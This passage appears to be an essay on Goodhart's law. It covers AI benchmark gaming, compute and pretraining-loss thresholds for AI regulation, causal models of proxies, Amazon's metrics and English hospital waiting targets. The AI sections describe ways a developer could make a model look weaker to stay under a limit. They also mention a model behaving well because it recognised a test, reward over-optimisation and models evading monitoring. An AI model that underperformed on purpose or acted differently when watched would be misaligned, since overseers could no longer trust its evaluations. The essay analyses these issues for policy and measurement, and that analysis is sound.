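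*Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes artificial rises in test scores to lax test security rather than high stakes, because they have also occurred on low-stakes tests. The evidence from Texas can't separate the two explanations, because the stakes there were high and teachers also gave the test to their own pupils and knew roughly what the questions would look like.

### AI leaderboards

AI developers compare their models on standard tests called benchmarks, and a good result attracts customers and investors. A model may do well because its training data included the questions, whether or not anyone intended this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such contamination, concludes that no single method detects every kind.

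A developer can also prepare a special version of a model for the test. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The version that came second was an experimental model, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. The released version came 32nd when the Arena ranked it.

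A study led by Shivalika Singh found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average, because of the optimizer's curse. Voters did prefer the experimental version's replies, but its rank was a poor guide to the model they could actually use.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the theory of performative prediction, has studied why benchmarks have driven progress despite such problems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. His research suggests that models' rankings can stay informative even when their scores do not. For example, when other researchers built a new set of test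 images in 2019 for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but their ranking barely changed.

A ranking stays accurate if everyone's score is too high by about the same amount, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case. Meta's experimental model didn't meet this condition, and the 20 Texan schools may not have either. As a remedy, Hardt and his colleagues proposed in 2025 giving every model the same practice on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. They tried this with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, and the rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely than before. But the testers must be able to train the models themselves, which developers of the leading commercial models often don't allow.

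## Training compute and pretraining loss as controls on AI capability

A benchmark measures an AI model after it has been built. Governments and companies that worry about dangerous abilities want to act sooner, so they have turned to the inputs used to forecast capability. Several laws already set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Both inputs have moved with capability in the past, but that doesn't show how well limiting either one would limit capability.

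### Why laws count operations

Developers first pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In 2020, a study led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found that the error in these predictions falls steadily as compute grows. Ten times as much compute, split well between a bigger model and more text, reduced the error by about 11%. Models with lower error were usually better at other tasks too, so compute was useful for forecasting capability.

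When European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the European threshold covered the largest models of the time and the American one covered only their successors.

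These thresholds are meant to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, which is easier than predicting what each one can do. Compute is a practical measure for this purpose because, as Epoch AI points out, developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable between companies.

### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 takes fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which would make up for about two years of progress at that rate, or one year if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

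Changes in training methods are harder to correct for. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the compute. Rules that count only the student's training leave out the compute used for the teacher. The EU also counts the compute that developers use to generate artificial training text, but Biden's order did not.

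Reinforcement learning after pretraining has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI probably made its reasoning model o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training that took less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference, yet a law that counts total training operations treats both kinds of training equally.

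In December 2026 Kaplan and McCandlish, who both now work at Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outside estimates had been much higher. A rule that applies only to models above 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic didn't need to evade the rule, because algorithms and training methods improved while the legal threshold stayed the same.

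According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to keep every training run to 10²⁶ operations or fewer and still stay at the frontier, without slowing its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But companies use much of it for experiments and generating data, which a count for one training run may leave out.

### Loss as a common limit

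Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of what pretraining has achieved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Over a test text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, that token contributes 0.92 to the sum. A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also use the term perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On a test taken from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026, scored 0.761. The typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) thus rose from 40% to 47%.

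Better algorithms and better data reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would correct one of the main faults of a compute threshold, which does not count these improvements when they use no extra compute.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the most important thing to track. Pretraining loss also sums up a broad range of abilities in one number. It saturates more slowly than benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Tracking it might even reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test.

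Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

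Models may reach that range soon. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months, compared with about one and a half years and nearly two and a half years at the older rate.

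Forecasts of new abilities are less reliable than forecasts of the loss itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly due to how OpenAI measured it.

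Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model seems to have reached Pachocki's range, although it is no better at prediction. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would be easy.

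### Similar loss, different abilities

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight while they are unsure how to align it. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

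Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and are taken from 机器之心's report of Kaplan's article. The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
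|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

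Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, when companies were starting to rely more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss did not start to fall faster until almost two years later. As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were nearly three years apart but differed little in loss, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come after pretraining.

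Limits on pretraining loss can fail through the causal mechanism. Pretraining contributes to capability, but a limit on loss restricts only that cause, and developers can still increase capability through reinforcement learning. Models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability depending on their later training, so loss fails Prentice's hardest condition for a surrogate.

### Looking worse on purpose

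Developers could also manipulate the loss, which is the adversarial mechanism. A developer facing a limit on loss would want its model to look worse, whereas Meta wanted its leaderboard entry to look as good as possible. Raising the loss can be easy. Suppose a developer changes a model with a loss of 0.732 so that, for one token in a hundred, it gives the right token a thousandth of the former probability. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.069, to 0.801. By this measure the model is now worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, but later training could reverse the change.

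In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code, or by training the model a little more to see whether its loss suddenly improves.

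A developer can also raise the loss without meaning to cheat. Kaplan's examples include changing how fast a model learns near the end of pretraining and using a training objective other than predicting the next token. Either could make the measured loss worse without harming the finished model. An auditor would struggle to tell whether such a change was a trick or ordinary research.

Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate than pretraining loss, because customers pay for a capable model, not for a low loss. To score worse on the index, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results. That argument is stronger for released models than for internal ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November and its best public model 179.4. A company could use an internal model at full strength while giving testers a weaker version.

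### Pressure towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make training more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. The Lucas critique applies here because the past relationship between loss and capability reflects how developers divided their effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a limit would change that division.

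The danger Kaplan expects from this shift is an example of the extremal mechanism. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, harder training makes the model pursue that reward more strongly, much as replies got worse when Gao and colleagues optimised too hard against their reward models. Some of Anthropic's recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

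Kaplan gave the results of automated audits of four models that went through later training together as evidence that better pretraining is safer. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The results compare stronger and weaker pretrained models, but his objection also depends on what happens when a developer applies more reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model.

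Lowering pretraining loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. Overall, he thinks it would be riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Pachocki might not disagree, since he proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements" and acknowledged that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.

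### Several measures, and who chooses them

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A company could still manipulate any one of these measures, but it would be harder to manipulate all of them consistently.

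Both companies have an interest in which measure the industry adopts. A limit on loss would leave OpenAI free to continue the kind of work that produced most of its gains from 2023 to 2025, and comparing losses per token without correction would put Anthropic closer to the limit. Anthropic runs its own version of the capability index, and it tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in their public one. It isn't always clear which choices serve a company's interests, because the higher scores would bring Anthropic to a limit on capability sooner, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its losses.

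Independent testers would make the choice less dependent on either company. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring everyone's loss. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to employees'.

### The case for limiting inputs

Nobody can measure a model's capability score until the model exists. By then, its developer may already be using it for research, and somebody may be able to steal it. A planned training run is visible months earlier, and a developer can measure loss during pretraining and stop training. Larsen and colleagues therefore support a limit on loss as a start, although it has faults and they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. One of their main worries is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in new models,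 so capability could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it.

Limiting compute might reduce this build-up, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this in two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. A larger β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more.

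Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay constant, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast as before, so does the time horizon.

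Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods were nearly the same at every size. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, increasing training compute alone tenfold makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, while increasing both kinds of compute tenfold eventually makes it about 7.7 times as long.

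In these equations, the effect of a compute limit also depends on which compute it covers. If a law stopped training runs from getting bigger but experimental compute kept growing at the same rate, the time horizon would still grow about 49% as fast as before. It could grow faster than that if companies moved their spare chips from training to experiments. Only a limit on total research compute would slow both the growth that comes from training compute and the growth that comes from experiments.

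Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The model predicts a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. For an 80% time horizon of one month, the delay is seven years. More ambitious milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. There are also hints in the data that extra compute helps less at larger sizes, which would make the delays longer.

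These dates depend on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because a company might soon have very large numbers of them. The model assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up its own improvement without more compute. That was easier to accept in 2025 than after METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was already making progress at Anthropic much faster. If AI systems can find better algorithms with few experiments, slowing the growth of compute will delay AI progress less than the model predicts.

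## When acting on a proxy works

A measure can still work after it becomes a target. For example, doctors prescribe statins to lower LDL cholesterol, and their patients have fewer heart attacks as a result.

If a proxy's error has light tails and is independent of the real quantity, choosing the option with the highest proxy value still gives better results on average, so random error doesn't explain why some proxies fail and others don't. In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth looks instead at how the proxy relates to the causes of the outcome.

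### Paths that bypass the proxy

Wentworth uses the story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners judged it by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Suppose the value of the factory's output depends only on the number of nails, their size and their strength. An extra machine affects only the number, so managers can safely use the count to decide which machine to buy. The mould's shape affects both number and size. A smaller mould produces more nails, so a manager who looks only at the count will keep shrinking it.

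Wentworth concludes that optimising the proxy is safe if the factory's decisions affect the value of its output only through the proxy. Optimising it can do harm only if decisions also affect that value in other ways, such as through size and strength, and the factory makes those worse to improve the proxy.

This rule holds only if the outcome keeps improving as the proxy rises. A fertiliser may affect wheat only through the nitrogen in the soil, but too much nitrogen still reduces the yield. The recorded figure must also match the proxy. A factory may need to make more nails to be worth more, but a clerk can enter a higher number in the ledger even if the factory has made no more nails.

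Even parallel paths often do no harm. Wentworth imagines a random causal network, with every setting in the factory also random. Optimising a proxy there will probably cause no Goodhart effect, at least at first. A random mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it makes giant nails, shrinking it produces more nails of a better size.

Real factories differ because people have already improved them. If a change would produce more nails without making them worse, the sales and quality departments both want it, so somebody makes it. The remaining changes help one department's figures and hurt the other's. Economists call this state Pareto optimal, meaning that nothing can be improved without making something else worse. Wentworth says that pushing the proxy further from there harms all the other objectives, though strictly it need only harm one. The push may still help overall if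 perfectionists have kept the factory making too few nails, but beyond some point it does more harm than good.

A numerical example, adapted from one by a reader of Wentworth's, illustrates this. Let x be the quantity of nails and y their quality. The value is x + y, and the factory can reach any combination where x² + y² ≤ 2. Managers raise x as far as they can and reduce y only when they have to.

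| Starting point | Value at the start | Highest value reached | Value at maximum x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful (x = 0.2, y = 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.41 |
| Efficient but perfectionist (x = 0.6, y = 1.28) | 1.88 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Efficient and well balanced (x = 1, y = 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The wasteful factory ends up better off than it started, even though its managers ignored quality and pushed much too hard. The same policy leaves both efficient factories worse off. A crude target is therefore most likely to help where there is a lot of slack. Wentworth expects most real systems to have little slack, because people readily agree on improvements that involve no trade-off. A lack of slack seems more likely in a firm with strong competitors than in a public service with a long record of failure.

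### Amazon's input metrics

Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* criticises the law for describing a danger without telling managers what to do about it. It recommends instead a list that the statistician Donald Wheeler credits to his colleague Brian Joiner: people under pressure to meet a target can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. If a factory has to make 10,000 widgets a month, its foreman can distort the system by saving the surplus from a good month for a bad one, or distort the data by running finished widgets from the warehouse past the counting machine again.

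Managers can make both tricks harder, but they also have to make real improvement possible. A sales team told to close 100 deals by the end of the quarter still may not know how to do it. The essay's advice is to find out which things the team can change directly and which of those affect the result.

Amazon's leaders review 400 to 500 figures in a weekly meeting that lasts 60 to 90 minutes. They spend little time on "output metrics" such as sales, which nobody can change directly. They mostly discuss "controllable input metrics", which staff can change and which the leaders believe affect the outputs. The leaders are in effect using a rough forecast model and testing it by changing its inputs.

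Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former Amazon executives, describe one such test in their book *Working Backwards*. When Amazon expanded beyond books, it measured its progress toward a wider selection by the number of new product pages. Teams added hundreds and even thousands of items, but sales did not rise. Some of the new products were in low demand and took up warehouse space that popular goods needed. Over many meetings, Amazon replaced the measure with the number of times customers viewed product pages, then with the percentage of those views in which the product was in stock, and finally with the percentage in which it was in stock and ready for two-day shipping.

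Suppose a team can either add 1,000 obscure items, all in stock and ready to ship, or restock popular items that have run out.

| Team's action | Pages | Page views | Views with item in stock | Views with item in stock and ready for two-day shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 | 80% | 60% |
| Adds obscure items | 2,000 | 101,000 | 80.2% | 60.4% |
| Restocks popular items | 1,000 | 100,000 | 90% | 70% |

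The original measure rewards only the obscure items, while the last two strongly favour restocking. But the team could raise its score on the final measure from 60% to 67% by deleting pages for out-of-stock items that drew 10,000 of the 100,000 views, which would leave customers with less to choose from. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, worried that the measure was too narrow, but agreed to try it for a while. According to Bryar and Carr, it worked as its supporters had hoped.

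Amazon can test an input by pushing it for a few weeks, or neglecting it, and seeing whether the output follows. In the online discussion of *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, a reader objected that this sounded like judging causes by feel, and asked whether randomised tests would be better. The author replied that managers need only a rough idea of what causes what, and that for many business questions they cannot get a precise one.

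Deliberately changing an input gives better evidence than a correlation in old records, but sales also vary with the season, prices and what competitors do. If a company tested 400 useless inputs and each had a 5% chance of seeming to work, about 20 would seem to work. Changing an input in randomly chosen product categories would be a stronger test where a company can afford it. The Amazon story comes from insiders, who give no sales figures, and the company might have grown with worse measures. Still, the story supports Commoncog's main point, because the page count misled Amazon only until somebody compared it with sales. A routine for making that comparison is more useful to a manager than a general warning about proxies.

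### Outputs, resources and the things in between

The economics writer Dan Davies would prefer managers to leave such measures alone. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he argues that Goodhart's law applies only to intermediate measures. If a vaccination programme sets a target for smallpox cases, the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox. The money and staff time the programme uses are real costs, so they aren't proxies either. Davies calls these resources "inputs", but Amazon uses the word differently. Intermediate measures, such as the number of clinic visits, come between the resources and the result, and they matter only because they tend to go with fewer cases.

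Following the management theorist Stafford Beer, Davies recommends agreeing on a result and a budget, then letting the people who do the work decide how to do it. On this view, anyone who has to worry about Goodhart's law is probably micromanaging people they don't trust. Davies admits that hardly anyone can delegate so completely. He advises everyone else to use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than to punish.

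By this division, Amazon's page views are an intermediate measure. Using one makes sense because a warehouse team cannot control the whole company's sales. Amazon's habit of replacing its measures is also close to Davies's second-best advice.

One of Davies's readers objected that officials can count only the smallpox cases that doctors detect and report. A government can reduce that number by testing less or by frightening the people who report. Davies regards inaccurate counting as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. He is right about what Goodhart meant, but either problem misleads a minister who relies on the count. The distinction is most useful for choosing a remedy. A measure of the result needs somebody independent to do the counting, so a central bank with an inflation target should not compile the inflation figures. An intermediate measure also needs evidence that changing it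 changes the result.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Patients want shorter waits for treatment, so by Davies's standard waiting time should make a good target. But patients also want good treatment, and hospitals keep the waiting records themselves.

In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for non-emergency inpatient treatment. It lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It also published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and threatened to dismiss unsuccessful ones. Critics called this "targets and terror". Scotland, which had gained control of its own health service in 1999, kept looser targets without serious penalties. Economists could therefore estimate

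effect of the policy = change in England − change in Scotland

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) found that the English policy cut the share of patients waiting over six months by about 20%, over nine months by 35% and over a year by 60%. It used three sources of data because the Scottish government's published figures left out many patients, such as those who had turned down an appointment. The omitted patients made up 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. Although Scotland's targets were loose, its published figures still understated long waits. They showed almost nobody waiting more than nine months by early 2004, but the share was over 10% with the omitted patients included.

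*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), by the same team, looked for side effects. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait exceeded by only one patient in ten fell by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11%. The study found no sign that hospitals sent patients home early or treated fewer emergencies. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, a large fall compared with an average of 1.7%.

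More than half of the 55 days comes from longer waits in Scotland. The regression results imply that this wait fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have risen without the policy, which is plausible because the two countries had similar trends before 2000 and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed the Scottish pattern. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) makes a similar comparison with Wales, and an earlier version of that work also found that the English regime shortened waits. England was also hiring more staff, and allowing for this made the 2007 paper's estimates smaller but did not remove them. Neither paper can separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the threats.

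Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" slower times to bring them under the limit. Some accident and emergency departments kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them within the four-hour target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

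Bevan and Hood point out that a met target may mean that all is well, that unmeasured work has suffered, that staff have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or that somebody has falsified the data. The figures look the same in all four cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. According to official figures, the share of A&E patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In surveys of patients over roughly the same period, it rose from 69% to 77%, so the improvement was real but less than half as large as officially reported.

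Death records provide another check. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied A&E visits from 2011 to 2013 and found a large spike in departures just before four hours. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the spike, and concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, apparently just to meet the target, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet 30-day deaths among affected patients were 14% lower. Across groups of patients, the reduction in deaths varied with how much waits had shortened, but not with how much the chance of admission had changed. This suggests that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

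The estimate depends on the patients whom staff hurried through being otherwise similar to the rest, and they were similar in the characteristics the researchers could check. Some of the spike at the deadline was gaming, but changing the recorded times would not have prevented any deaths.

Propper and colleagues also found manipulation. They compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter. For each extra percentage point, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more from the waiting list and temporarily suspended 8 more. Most of the response was therefore extra treatment. But nobody knows what happened to the removed patients, and death rates would not show non-fatal harm such as blindness.

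The two bodies of evidence are compatible. English hospitals as a whole had enough slack, or enough new money, to shorten waits without more deaths. The eye clinic met its target by diverting effort from work that nobody was counting, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument if the department had no slack left.

### Four conditions and what they cost

Acting on a proxy is safest when somebody has tested whether changing it changes the outcome. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) points out that rewarding students for attending class may only fill the room with sleeping students. A test takes time, and some people have to go without the policy while it runs. British governments usually introduce a policy everywhere at once, and the comparison with Scotland was possible only because Scottish patients were not under the English regime. Amazon learned that its page count was wrong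 by filling warehouses with goods that few people wanted.

It also helps to limit how far people push the proxy. The hospital regime was harsh on managers, but it set a maximum wait and did not reward hospitals for minimising every wait. Propper and colleagues think that announcing the steps in advance may have given hospitals time to reorganise. But people who have reached a limit have little reason to improve further. Raising next year's target for those who did well this year creates a different problem, familiar to Soviet planners. A sensible factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because the extra output would become part of the next plan.

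A separate measurement of the real quantity can show when the proxy has stopped working. Amazon's finance department checks the figures in the weekly meeting and has no stake in how they look. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the hospital data, and recommended unpredictable inspections. They compare these to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Inspectors and surveys cost money, and the separate measurement has to stay out of the reward system, or it becomes another target. For example, there is anecdotal evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates made them reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often had the most to gain. For a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year, one extra death can raise the rate from 2% to 3%.

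Finally, the people in charge must be free to replace a measure that has stopped working. But each replacement makes it harder to compare years, and a manager could also change the measure to hide a failure. Manheim notes that choosing a measure after people have acted makes it hard to game, but may seem unfair or lead to real corruption.

Companies have more of this freedom than governments, which is one reason to agree with Commoncog that its methods probably won't work for broad social policy. In 2024 the Labour government promised that by 2029, 92% of patients in England would wait no more than 18 weeks for treatment. The health service has not met that standard for about a decade, and only about 65% of waits are now that short (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). A minister who replaced the 18-week standard now would seem to be avoiding blame,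 even if the new measure were better for patients.
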